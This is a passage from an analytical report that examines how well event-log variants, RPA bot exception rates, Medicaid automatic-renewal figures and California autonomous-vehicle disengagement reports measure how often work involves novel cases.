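A building permit log from a Dutch municipality is more extreme. In *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge*, Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2024) count 752 variants in 753 cases. Only two applications followed the same sequence, and the estimated missing mass is 99.7%. Logs from four other municipalities are similar, with 97% to 99.8% as many variants as cases.

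Tama, Comuzzi and Ko (2020), in *An empirical investigation of different classifiers, encoding and ensemble schemes*, give counts for several more logs and the number of variants needed to cover 80% of cases, which can narrow the limits. In the log of computer incidents at Volvo, the 767 most common variants cover 80% of cases. The other 1,511 variants share the remaining 1,511 cases, so each occurs exactly once, and the missing mass is at least 20%.

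| Log | Cases | Variants | Estimated missing mass | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications, status changes only | 31,509 | 102 | At most 0.3% | Rafiei and van der Aalst |
| Traffic fines in an Italian city | 10,000 | 44 | At most 0.4% | Tama and colleagues |
| Billing at a regional hospital | 10,000 | 288 | At most 3% | Tama and colleagues |
| Help desk of a software company | 3,804 | 154 | At most 4% | Tama and colleagues |
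| Computer incidents at Volvo | 7,554 | 2,278 | 20% to 30% | Tama and colleagues |
| Sepsis patients | 1,050 | 845 | 61% to 80% | Rafiei and van der Aalst |
| Building permits | 753 | 752 | 99.7% | Buliga and colleagues |

The ranking is plausible because fines and bills follow fixed procedures, while doctors decide what to do next for each patient. But the percentages are much harder to believe as estimates of how often staff meet something new. If they were accurate, almost every application to the permit office would be unprecedented, and the Chao1 formula would give an estimate of at least 283,000 kinds of permit case.

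### How the level of detail changes the answer

The low figure for the loan log depends on Rafiei and van der Aalst's decision to leave out the groups of events for offers and staff work. *The Interplay Between High-Level Problems and The Process Instances* (2023) describes the bank's full procedure. After assessing an application, the bank sends the customer an offer, and an employee later calls to answer questions. The customer then sends in documents, which the bank checks and may have to request again, and sometimes the bank makes another offer. The restricted log keeps only the application events, so it omits much of this back and forth with customers.

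Buliga and colleagues use a fuller version of the log, with 36 kinds of event instead of 10. It has 2,087 variants in 31,413 cases, and the upper limit on the missing mass rises from 0.3% to 6.6%. Both versions cover nearly the same bank customers and loans. Buliga and colleagues had prepared their version for prediction experiments, so the raw log could give a different figure.

The sepsis log can change just as much in the other direction. Rafiei and van der Aalst tested software that removes events so that an outsider cannot identify an individual patient. A mild setting kept 12 of the 16 kinds of activity and still left 842 variants. A stricter setting kept six kinds and about a quarter of the events, leaving 34 variants for the same 1,050 patients. The estimated missing mass would then be at most 3%, compared with at least 61% for the original log.

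Data cleaning can also remove rare sequences before anyone counts them. *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* (2024) tests a program that draws process diagrams from event logs. One of its test logs, from 2012, covers loan applications at the same Dutch bank. The researchers filtered out infrequent sequences, which left 612 variants in 9,333 cases. Tama and colleagues report 4,366 variants in the full log of 13,087 cases.

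The two logs differ by 3,754 variants and 3,754 cases, so each deleted variant must have occurred exactly once, assuming both papers define variants the same way. In the whole log, these singletons give an estimated missing mass of about 29%. In the cleaned log, the estimate would be close to zero. The filter makes sense for drawing a readable diagram of the usual procedure, but someone with only the cleaned file could conclude that the bank hardly ever saw anything new.

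Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024) argue in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery* that whether a log is representative depends on the question an analyst wants to answer. A log could contain nearly all the activities in a process but lack many of the sequences in which they occur. Neither a list of activities nor a list of sequences groups cases by the handling they need, which is how the accounts department sorted its invoices.

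### New sequences and hard cases

Variants multiply quickly even when every step is routine. If a nurse can take four samples in any order, those four steps can occur in 24 sequences. A patient who stays an extra day and has one more blood test adds another variant, even though ward staff wouldn't find the case unusual.

A small number of choices can make nearly every case unique, as in the permit log. If a procedure contains 18 independent yes-or-no choices, such as whether to ask for a missing drawing, and each is equally likely to go either way, there are about 262,000 possible sequences. Among 753 cases, the expected number of pairs with the same sequence is then about one, which matches the permit log. Real choices are neither independent nor evenly split, so a real procedure would need more of them to produce this much variety. But these applications average 55 recorded events each,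 drawn from 396 kinds, which leaves plenty of room for choices. Software that could make each choice correctly could also handle combinations it had not seen before.

Attempts to predict the next event in a case provide some evidence that new sequences consist largely of familiar parts. Tama and colleagues tested standard machine-learning methods that make this prediction from the previous three to five events. The best methods were right about 85% of the time on logs with little variety and about 65% of the time on the sepsis, Volvo and 2012 loan logs. Variety made prediction harder, but even these simple methods were usually right on logs where many complete sequences were unique. The 65% does not show how well software would do the work, because predicting that a doctor will order a blood test is much easier than knowing how to treat the patient.

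Conversely, a common sequence can contain a hard case. Two sepsis patients may both receive antibiotics at the same point, but one is allergic to the usual drug and the doctor has to find a substitute. If the log records only that each patient received antibiotics, both cases look the same. The notice from the bankrupt supplier's trustee, described earlier, might appear in an accounts log as a received document, a changed bank account and a payment, just like a supplier's ordinary change of bank. Strong and Miller's 8% of orders with uncaught exceptions had also passed through order processing as though they were finished.

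Counts of variants can therefore be too high, when harmless differences in order create new variants, or too low, when the difficulty lies in the content of a document, a conversation or a patient's history. These errors may not cancel out. The figure of 99.7% for the permit log seems far too high. The figure of 0.3% for the restricted loan log could easily be too low, because an application with a forged payslip may go through the same status changes as any other rejected application.

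### Species estimation applied to logs

Several research groups have applied the ecologists' methods to event logs. *Estimating Global Completeness of Event Logs* (2021) treats log completeness as a special case of the problem of counting unseen species, and compares existing estimators on real and artificial logs. *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) presents a free program that makes such estimates and lets the user choose what counts as a species, such as a single activity, a pair of consecutive activities or a whole variant.

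The program reports both completeness and coverage, which can differ widely. Completeness is the share of all types that appear in the log, while coverage is the share of future cases whose type is already in the log. In the hypothetical accounts department from the previous section, the log held 150 of an estimated 240 types, so its completeness was about 63%, but its coverage was 94%. The program also estimates how many more cases an organisation would need to collect to reach a chosen level of completeness.

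*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a log with nine events in the order A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. If each activity is a species, A occurs three times, B and C twice, and D and E once. A slightly adjusted version of the Good–Turing formula then gives a coverage of 82%. If the species are pairs of consecutive activities, six of the seven distinct pairs occur only once, and the same formula gives 28%.

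Imenkamp and colleagues mainly aim to decide how far back an analyst should look when the work is changing. Most existing methods use a fixed window of recent events, such as 20 events or one day. Their method instead adds events to the window until the estimated coverage reaches a threshold, then starts a new one, so varied work gets longer windows than repetitive work.

The program also detects the point at which further events add little coverage, and it lowers the threshold if coverage stops rising, so that a window cannot stay open forever. The researchers prefer coverage to completeness because a recording error may produce a type that never occurs again. One such type keeps completeness below 100% permanently, but its effect on coverage shrinks as the window grows.

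In a test on an artificial log that gradually became more complex, the average window grew from 9.3 events before the change to 11.3 during it and 13.3 afterwards. The researchers then had software draw a process diagram from each window of real data and scored how well the diagram matched the events, on a scale from zero to one. On the sepsis log, the adaptive windows averaged 0.76, compared with 0.61 for windows of exactly 20 events and 0.62 for windows that began whenever a patient registered in the emergency room. The comparison gives the new method a slight advantage, because the 0.76 comes from whichever of the three definitions of a species worked best on that log.

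The method's windows are very short for estimating novelty. On the sepsis log they averaged 14.5 events, the same as the average for one patient. A window of that size may contain most of the activities in current use, but an analyst cannot tell from it how many kinds of patient are still to come. The same rule could be applied with whole variants as species, but all 1,050 sepsis cases together would then reach a coverage of at most 39%. With a fixed threshold of 90%, the first window would still be open at the end of the log.

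## Software bots and straight-through processing

An event log shows the route each case took, but usually not whether software could have handled the case alone. Records from automation already in use are better evidence of this, because they show which cases finished and which stopped. Much of this automation consists of robotic process automation (RPA) bots, scripts that follow fixed rules to operate ordinary software as a clerk would. A bot may stop because a case is novel, but it will also stop because someone left out a digit or moved a button, and such routine problems seem to be far more common.

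### How a bot works and why it stops

A developer builds a bot by recording or writing out a clerk's steps, such as opening a program and copying a number from one field to another. The bot then repeats those steps for each case in a queue.

UiPath, a large maker of RPA software, divides bot failures into two kinds. One is the business exception, in which the data for a case are missing or wrong. In UiPath's example, a bot copies employees' phone numbers into a financial program, which rejects a number that lacks a digit. Retrying would not help, so by default the software does not retry the case, and a person has to correct the number.

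If the financial program freezes, the bot cannot find the field and stops with an application exception, meaning a technical fault in the software it operates. The employee and the number are both ordinary. The company can set the automation software to retry the case automatically, since the program may have recovered by then.

Some application exceptions result from drift and do not go away on their own. *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, an article from The Enterprisers Project, explains that many bots find a field by its position on the screen, so a new layout can prevent them from finding the right one. A developer can make the bot look for the field's label instead, but the program's next release may change the label. Until someone repairs the bot, it can fail on every case, including routine ones.

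Only business exceptions can reflect novelty in the work itself, and most don't, because they come from familiar problems such as a missing digit. The labels in a bot's log are also an imperfect guide, because the developer decides which failures get which label and is least likely to have written a check for a case nobody foresaw. Suppose an employee has a foreign phone number too long for the field. If the developer wrote a check for length, the bot will log a business exception. Without that check, the bot might stop at the next screen with what looks like a technical fault, or save a shortened number and report success.

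### The claim that 30 to 50% of projects fail

The most widely repeated statistic about bots comes from the consulting firm EY, whose *Get ready for robots* (2016) reports that its consultants had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". The brochure does not give the number of projects, the period or a definition of failure. It mentions work in 20 countries and says clients often called EY in after a first attempt had failed, so failures would be overrepresented in its experience. EY also had a commercial interest in reporting that projects often fail, since it sold help with them.

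The figure is for projects, and each project may involve several bots and many thousands of cases. A project can fail even if its bots work. In one of the brochure's examples, staff whose work a bot has taken over gradually take on other tasks, the planned savings never appear, and managers refuse to approve the next phase. Most of the 10 common problems the brochure lists are of this sort, including a missing business case, poorly trained developers and computers that are not ready in time.

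The item most closely related to novel cases is trying to automate too much of a process. EY recommends starting with the lowest-value 70% and leaving the other 30% to people, because it often needs convoluted rules for exceptions and can double the time a project takes.

The claim was stated more firmly as others repeated it. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) and an EY web page about bot risks both attribute the figure to "an EY study" without describing its method. *How to conduct successful business process automation projects?* (Schlegel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 book for a failure rate of 30–50% among all RPA projects, not just initial ones. *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation* (Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel, 2024) puts the rate at around 50%, citing other researchers.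 Neither paper adds its own data on the failure rate.

### Twelve bots measured case by case

*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) counts cases instead of projects. It covers 12 automated processes, 10 in banking and two in human resources, with 90 to 1,650 cases each. Two of the processes had run for more than two years and served as examples of bots that worked well. The others had recently gone live and, according to Průcha, were causing serious problems.

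Průcha compared each bot's success rate, the share of cases it processed successfully, with several measures of how much its processing time varied. Success rate was most closely related to the coefficient of mean deviation, which is the average distance of each case's processing time from the bot's mean time, divided by that mean. For example, a bot that averages 100 seconds per case, with cases an average of 20 seconds above or below that, has a coefficient of 0.2.

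Průcha also counted outliers, treating a case as an outlier if its time fell outside the range containing the middle half of the cases by more than 1.5 times that range's width.

| Process | Cases | Success rate | Coefficient of mean deviation | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFP | 400 | 100% | 0.24 | 0% |
| P9 | 310 | 99% | 0.06 | 0.9% |
| P10 | 90 | 99% | 0.11 | 18.0% |
| P1 | 440 | 96% | 0.12 | 8.2% |
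| P8 | 1,650 | 94% | 0.2 | 7.6% |
| P2 | 150 | 93% | 0.26 | 4.8% |
| P3 | 450 | 91% | 0.36 | 27.7% |
| P6 | 380 | 82% | 0.21 | 17.6% |
| P5 | 420 | 69% | 0.34 | 25.2% |
| P7 | 90 | 57% | 0.5 | 9.5% |
| P4 | 90 | 19% | 0.51 | 7.1% |
| MP | 1,000 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.1% |

Bots with more variable processing times succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.91. The correlation is still about −0.8 without the two bots that had the lowest success rates. The share of outliers had a correlation of only 0.19 with the success rate, and Průcha concludes that outliers do not influence it. That conclusion is a little too strong, because with a sample of 12 the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

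The study measured only how long each case took, so its results don't show that bots fail on varied work or that occasional odd cases are harmless. An outlier may be a routine case that ran while the bank's computers were slow, and a novel case may take no longer than usual if it makes the bot stop at once. Průcha gives foreign-currency payments as an example of an unusual case that can complicate processing, but does not count such cases.

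The direction of causation is also uncertain. Unusual input could both cause failures and make processing times vary, but a bot that keeps crashing at different steps will have uneven times even if all its cases are alike. A confidentiality agreement prevented Průcha from describing the processes in detail, and the paper does not break down the failures by cause.

The distribution of failures suggests that novelty explains few of them. The 12 bots together completed about 74% of some 5,470 cases, and one bot, MP, accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. MP failed on 95% of its 1,000 cases, and a general fault seems a much more likely explanation than 950 novel cases.

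### What people discover after launch

The two interview studies from 2024 give some idea of what goes wrong once a bot is in use. Kraus and colleagues interviewed six consultants, and Schlegel and colleagues interviewed 10 RPA experts and reviewed 29 publications. Neither study counts the exceptions discovered after launch, so we can't tell from them how often these occur.

Some exceptions are surprising only because nobody wrote the procedure down. Consultants told Kraus and colleagues that companies rarely have documentation for a process and that employees often carry it out with little understanding of it. One warned that gaps in the analysis may emerge only while developers are building the bot. Dijkman and colleagues note that organisations develop their forms and software from models of their processes. At the electronics manufacturer described earlier, the model lacked the path that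 most cases followed. A bot built from that model would probably have stopped on most cases, even though staff handled them every day.

After a bot's launch, the consultants complained mainly about updates to the programs it uses, small changes to the websites it reads and changes in its source data. One said that constantly adjusting a bot to new source data could ruin the business case for it. The developers of the hospital bot described below say it has the same weakness.

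Testing can catch some of these problems in advance. One expert told Schlegel and colleagues that the test system must match the live one exactly, except for its data. But even tests on an exact copy of the software will miss any kind of case that isn't in the test data.

Judging from the interviews, drift may cause more repair work than novel cases do, but it is also easier to notice. A changed screen can stop every case at once, while a clerk may deal with a single invoice of an unknown kind without telling the developer.

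### How many cases finish without a human

The straight-through processing rate is the share of cases that software completes without human involvement. *Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation* (Stevens, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a bot at a New York hospital system that records when patients are due for their next colonoscopy. Other clinics send in their reports, often by fax. A machine-learning model searches each report for the recommended date, and if its confidence is high enough, the bot compares the date with the patient's record and updates the record.

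Between October 2023 and the end of 2024, the system processed 16,563 reports and updated the record for 4,512 of them (27%). It sent 10,722 (65%) to a queue for staff to check because the model had not found a date with enough confidence. The bot received the remaining 1,329 but left the records unchanged because of a business exception.

A trial before launch shows why so many reports reached the queue. The model passed only 265 of 690 reports to the bot. Staff read the other 425 and found that 295 contained no follow-up date and that the model had missed a date in 130. The most common exception was therefore a date the clinic had left out, which is hardly a novel case.

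The team had defined nine business exceptions before launch. Three of them protected screening dates set by a doctor or for a particular patient, and the other six covered problems such as mismatched dates or a missing order. Five reasons account for all 1,329 cases.

| Reason the bot left the record unchanged | Reports | Share of reports that reached the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient outside the standard screening age | 485 | 8.3% |
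| A doctor or other provider had already updated the date | 398 | 6.8% |
| Patient had an individual screening interval | 225 | 3.9% |
| Patient had had a more recent procedure | 189 | 3.2% |
| Dates in the report and the record did not match | 32 | 0.6% |

Many of these cases probably needed no human either, because when a doctor had already entered a date, the right response was to leave it alone. An exception rate can therefore overstate the work left for people.

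The source of the documents made a large difference. Stevens and colleagues also ran a modified version of the system on 80,864 reports from the hospital's own procedures, where the medical task was much the same, and it updated 72% of the records.

Public benefits provide a much larger sample. Medicaid is the main American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and a smaller programme, CHIP, covers children. States must regularly check whether each member still qualifies. In an ex parte renewal, the state checks using data it already has, such as wage records, and the member does not have to send anything.

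According to CMS's *April 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the federal agency that oversees both programmes, 5.8 million people were due for renewal that month. States renewed 47% of them ex parte and 22% after they returned a form. Another 15% lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as missing paperwork, and 5% turned out to be ineligible. The remaining 12% were still waiting at the end of the month. The report does not record why the data on hand were insufficient for the 53% who were not renewed ex parte.

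The ex parte rate can overstate the straight-through rate, because a caseworker may still do the checking. The *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025), from the Georgetown research centre CCF, found that systems in 29 states handled more than half of ex parte renewals automatically. If a state had an ex parte rate of 47% and automated exactly half of those renewals, only about 24% of all renewals would go through without human involvement.

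New applications need people more often. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, a report on the same survey by the health policy organisation KFF, found that only a quarter of states automated at least half of these decisions. States may hold less information about new applicants than about existing members, so the finding need not mean that new applicants have more unusual circumstances.

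Companies that sell automation report much higher rates. EY claimed in 2016 that bots combined with online self-service could deliver "nearly 100% straight-through processing", but named no client and gave no number of cases. Self-service may achieve part of this by shifting exceptions to customers. If an online form rejects an incomplete phone number, the customer has to fix it, and the company's records will show a case that no employee handled.

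### Why an exception rate is not a novelty rate

The hospital's table could not show novel cases because the bot could record only the reasons on its list. An unforeseen kind of report would have ended up under an existing heading, in the queue or among the successful updates. No reason in the table occurs just once, so the Good–Turing formula would put the chance of a new kind of exception at zero, but that estimate is useless here because the team fixed the categories in advance.

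People who check finished cases can find problems that are missing from the log. In the hospital's trial, staff found that three of the 265 reports that reached the bot (about 1%) had led to a wrong update. The bot had relied on an older report or overridden a doctor's change. The team had meant its rules to prevent both mistakes, so these were not clearly novel cases either.

Exception rates can also change sharply while the cases stay the same. Temporary federal waivers had let states renew people's Medicaid coverage on easier terms, for example because they already qualified for food assistance. Several of the waivers expired at the end of June 2025. Georgetown CCF's *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) reports that New Hampshire's ex parte renewal rate then fell from 74.4% to 26.8% in a single quarter, and California's from 78.0% to 35.7%. Both states had given up most of the easier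 terms. No other state's rate fell by more than 10 percentage points.

California's automatic renewal rate probably fell between spring and summer because the state had stopped using most of the methods that made cases easy, rather than because the people due for renewal had become much more unusual. Changes in method can also raise rates. TechTarget describes a federal project that increased the number of renewals four states could process automatically by showing them how to use more sources of data. In April 2026, ex parte (automatic) renewal rates ranged from 5% to 82% across the states, and differences in rules and computer systems could account for much of that range.

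Organisations also tend to automate their easiest work first, which keeps the exception rate low. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) treats a small number of deviating paths and software exceptions as a sign that a process suits a bot. The researchers tried the framework on an event log in which about one case in 20 failed. The log did not record the causes of exceptions, so they could not tell whether the system or its users were at fault, let alone whether any of the cases were new.

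A bot's low exception rate can be misleading when the bot gets only the simplest cases. Suppose the accounts department from the earlier examples receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 20 are novel. It gives a bot the 700 that look simplest and leaves the other 300 to clerks. The bot stops on 14 invoices, so its exception rate is 2%. If only two of the novel invoices go to the bot, its novelty rate is about 0.3%, while the clerks' is 6%. If a manager saw the bot's low exception rate and automated the other 300 invoices, novel cases would be about 20 times as common in the newly automated work.

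A low exception rate may also mean that a bot lacks the checks it needs. EY describes an investment bank whose bot was supposed to email customers confirmations of their trades at the end of each day. The bank discovered that the customers' email address fields were empty. EY presents this as a failure of testing. Empty fields are a very familiar kind of exception, and a simple check could have flagged each one as a business exception, which would have raised the bot's exception rate.

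## Disengagement reports from autonomous vehicle tests

Companies usually test autonomous cars with a safety driver behind the wheel because a car in traffic can't wait long for help. From 2014 until April 2026, California required these companies to report how often autonomous driving ended because of a technical failure or for safety. For years, these reports were the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. But they rarely give enough detail to tell whether the situation was novel, the software failed in an ordinary one, or the driver was being cautious.

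### What companies had to report

California's legal definition of a disengagement covered autonomous mode ending either after a failure in the technology was detected or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, it covered any deactivation needed to protect the car, its occupants or the public, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing.

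Each year, every company sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) its test mileage and an entry for every disengagement. Each entry gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who or what ended autonomous mode, and a written description of the cause (Ward, 2024, *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*).

Companies could leave out of their disengagement reports any tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the press release for the last report. They could also leave out systems below Level 3, the lowest level on the industry's scale at which the car does all the driving, though a human may have to take over.

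Commercial service was exempt from reporting too, and the unreported share of driving grew as the technology matured. According to the Assembly paper, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. Waymo's last disengagement figures cover 3.3 million miles of tests. By the end, the reports therefore probably left out most of Waymo's driving, including the ordinary taxi trips that would be most useful for estimating how often real work involves novel cases.

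### The published figures

The usual summary of the reports is a company's test mileage divided by its number of disengagements.

| Company | Miles per disengagement, by reporting year |
|---|---|
| Waymo | About 5,600 (2017), 11,000 (2018), 13,219 (2019), 19,234 (2025) |
| Cruise | About 5,200 (2018), 12,221 (2019) |
| Zoox | About 1,700 (2019), 60,682 (2025) |
| Apple | About 1 (2018), 118 (2019) |
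| Nuro | 2,044 (2024), 646 (2025) |

The first two Waymo figures come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), by the consultant Brad Templeton. Claims Journal gives the figures for 2019, when 62 companies drove nearly 2.9 million autonomous miles, and reports that Cruise's figure had risen 134% in a year. The 2024 and 2025 figures are from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*.

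The last report covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. Nuro, which is developing driverless taxis with Uber, had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, compared with 103 in 210,544 miles the year before. The increase is too large to be chance unless many of the disengagements occurred in clusters. Consumer Watchdog, which opposes Uber's ballot measure to limit its legal liability, presented the change as a sign that Nuro's technology was unproven. The totals are consistent with that, but also with Nuro having moved its tests to harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner.

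Zoox's figure rests on only 20 disengagements. If these occurred independently, its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles.

Nearly half of the test miles in the last report, 4.2 million, had no driver on board. The mileages that Consumer Watchdog gives for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro add up to 4.7 million, about the same as the state total for tests with a driver, so they probably leave out driverless tests. If so, Waymo's average of 19,234 miles between disengagements by the car or its safety driver doesn't cover the company's driverless tests.

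### What caused the disengagements

Many of the written descriptions are too short to show what happened on the road. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, quote typical examples, including "Motion planning timed out" from Apple and "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" from Uber.

Companies also reused their wording. Ward found only 312 distinct descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements reported for 2023, an average of 21 disengagements per description. Like the hospital bot's fixed list of exceptions, these stock phrases cannot be used as case types for the Good–Turing estimate.

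Researchers have nevertheless tried to sort the causes, though one team had to discard most of the data. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, states that the team kept 5,731 of the 159,840 disengagements California's companies reported between September 2014 and November 2018. About 147,000 of the discarded disengagements came from Apple and Uber, which had repeated the same few descriptions. The team also removed disengagements caused by a car being outside the conditions it was designed for, although these may well have included some of the novel cases.

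Zhang and colleagues used software to extract and classify the causes of disengagements in reports for 2014 to 2020, again excluding reports from Apple and Uber. Of 9,511 causes, 7,196 were faults in the car's own system, such as a planning error or a wrong speed command. Another 1,534 were the test driver's discomfort or caution. Other road users accounted for 338 and the environment for 223.

Khan and colleagues classified the reports for 2022 and 2023 by the part of the system that fell short. Prediction errors, mostly misjudgments of what another road user would do, were the largest category at 24%. Planning accounted for 21%, perception and general system faults for 17% each, vehicle control for 11%, and errors in locating the vehicle for 9%. Only 1% of the causes lay outside the driving system. Drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, some purely out of caution, but the categories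 do not separate the precautionary ones from the rest.

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, had better evidence because they could examine the car's logs. They tested a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software for 236 km (147 miles) over four days in September 2025. People took control 30 times, about once every five miles. An expert who reviewed each event attributed 12 to perception, eight to planning, three to hardware, one to an error in locating the car and six to an over-cautious driver.

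All 26 rides used the same suburban route, and many of the problems involved ordinary things. The van failed to detect a bus, lost track of objects and got stuck behind parked vehicles. Some of the most dangerous failures were unrelated to the surroundings. Twice, the link between the software and the van broke during a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

| Study | What it classified | Faults in the driving system or vehicle | Driver caution | Other causes |
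|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9,511 causes, 2014–2020 | 76% | 16% | 6% other road users and environment, 2% miscellaneous |
| Khan and colleagues | Reports for 2022 and 2023 | 99% | No separate category | 1% |
| Seegert and colleagues | 30 disengagements of one van, 2025 | 80% | 20% | No separate category |

None of the three studies had a category for novelty. They recorded which component failed and usually not what exposed the weakness. If a car failed to recognise the construction worker in yellow clothing from Koopman and Widen's example, researchers would probably have filed the event under perception. The 6% in the first row is therefore not a measure of novel situations, and it may include ordinary rain and ordinary bad driving. Applied to Waymo's 174 disengagements in the last report, 6% would give about 10 events, or one in roughly 320,000 miles, but the true number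 caused by novel situations could be well above or below that.

Some failures clearly start inside the driving system. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the Assembly paper, a diagnostic function could wrongly flag a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. Nothing in that account suggests the road was unusual.

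### Why the rates mislead

The DMV warned against ranking companies by these figures. A spokesman told Claims Journal in 2020 that companies had different goals and tested in different ways, places and conditions. The press release for the last report describes the data as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Companies had a lot of freedom over what to count as a disengagement. Between 2014 and 2018, the average across all companies was one disengagement every 23 miles, but Apple and Uber accounted for about 92% of all disengagements, so the average was a very poor guide to how the other companies' cars performed. Apple's figure rose from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in one year, and better software seems unlikely to explain all of that.

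The rules made such differences possible because someone had to judge whether safety had required a takeover. The California DMV's own descriptions of the rules also vary. The legal definition of a disengagement covered failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

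Companies also test on different roads. Claims Journal notes that Cruise did all its California tests in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also used suburbs or freeways, where drivers usually intervene less. Companies that want to improve their cars have a reason to look for difficult roads. Waymo told the state in its 2016 filing that it set its thresholds conservatively because its aim during tests was to gather as much data as possible, not to minimise disengagements. A company that kept moving to harder streets as its software improved might show no progress in its disengagement rate.

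Safety drivers also distort the data. Templeton explains that companies train them to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, and that Waymo then simulates what the car would have done without the takeover. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), such simulations suggest that about one in five of the manual takeovers Waymo reported would otherwise have ended in a collision.

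Rates can therefore improve without any change in the car. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in a million miles, and 20 of these takeovers prevent a collision. The company reports 10,000 miles per disengagement. If the drivers come to trust the car and stop making half of the 80 unnecessary takeovers, the figure rises to almost 17,000. A manager who rewarded low disengagement rates could produce the same improvement more dangerously, by making drivers reluctant to intervene. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring by disengagement rate creates this kind of odd incentive.

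A car may also keep driving after misinterpreting a situation. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its taxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Errors like these may not produce a disengagement when no driver is on board to intervene. Seegert and colleagues counted only human takeovers because their van could not detect when it had gone beyond its limits, which means its detection rate for novel cases, in the terms used earlier, was zero.

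### What the reports can still show

Most of these objections are weaker for comparisons of one company's results in successive years. Waymo's rise from 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017 to 11,000 in 2018 would be good evidence of better software if the company kept its routes, driver training and counting rules roughly the same. The reports don't establish that it did, but these conditions are likely to differ less between consecutive years at one company than between competitors.

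The entries also contain more information than the annual averages. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses the date of each disengagement and each vehicle's monthly mileage from December 2017 to November 2019. In that analysis, Waymo and Cruise had around 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Monthly data can also show a gradual decline or a sudden jump that an annual average would hide.

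It also helps to separate disengagements initiated by drivers from those initiated by the system. Ward cites a study of reports up to 2019 in which system-initiated disengagements became less common as cars accumulated miles, while the rate of manual ones remained high. Drivers' continued distrust of the technology may therefore have partly hidden its improvement. But a falling rate of system-initiated disengagements does not necessarily mean the technology improved, since a car that gets worse at detecting its own faults will also disengage less.

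The written causes are at least good enough to identify recurring weaknesses that engineers can act on. In Ward's analysis, 1,926 disengagements in 2023, or 29% of the total, came from a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory plan for the car's movement. But Ward also mentions an attempt to turn the reports into test scenarios, which ran into difficulty because many reports lacked the information needed to reconstruct the event.

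Some detail was missing because companies left it out, although they were required to describe conditions such as weather, traffic and construction well enough to explain what had triggered each disengagement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that companies were not explaining the circumstances adequately and that some of their objections to the reports seemed disingenuous. His criticism is fair, since a company that called the data uninformative could have written better descriptions.

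### The rules since April 2026

On April 28, 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures. The DMV wrote in its statement of reasons that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and asked for measures more directly connected to safety. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what each type of permit holder must now report, which includes four main measures in addition to crashes and police notices of traffic violations.

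| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, and commercial Level 3 cars |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and must be retrieved or driven away by a human, either on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests and commercial driverless vehicles |
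| Hard braking | On a road with a limit of at least 35 mph, a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) | All tests, but not commercial service |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven | All tests and commercial service |

System failures are probably a worse measure of novel cases than disengagements were. A car that works as designed can still misjudge a situation its designers never imagined, and a company could reasonably decide that no malfunction had occurred. The definition includes degraded performance, so some novel cases may qualify. The new rule also excludes purely precautionary takeovers, so the count is cleaner but can't be used to continue the old series.

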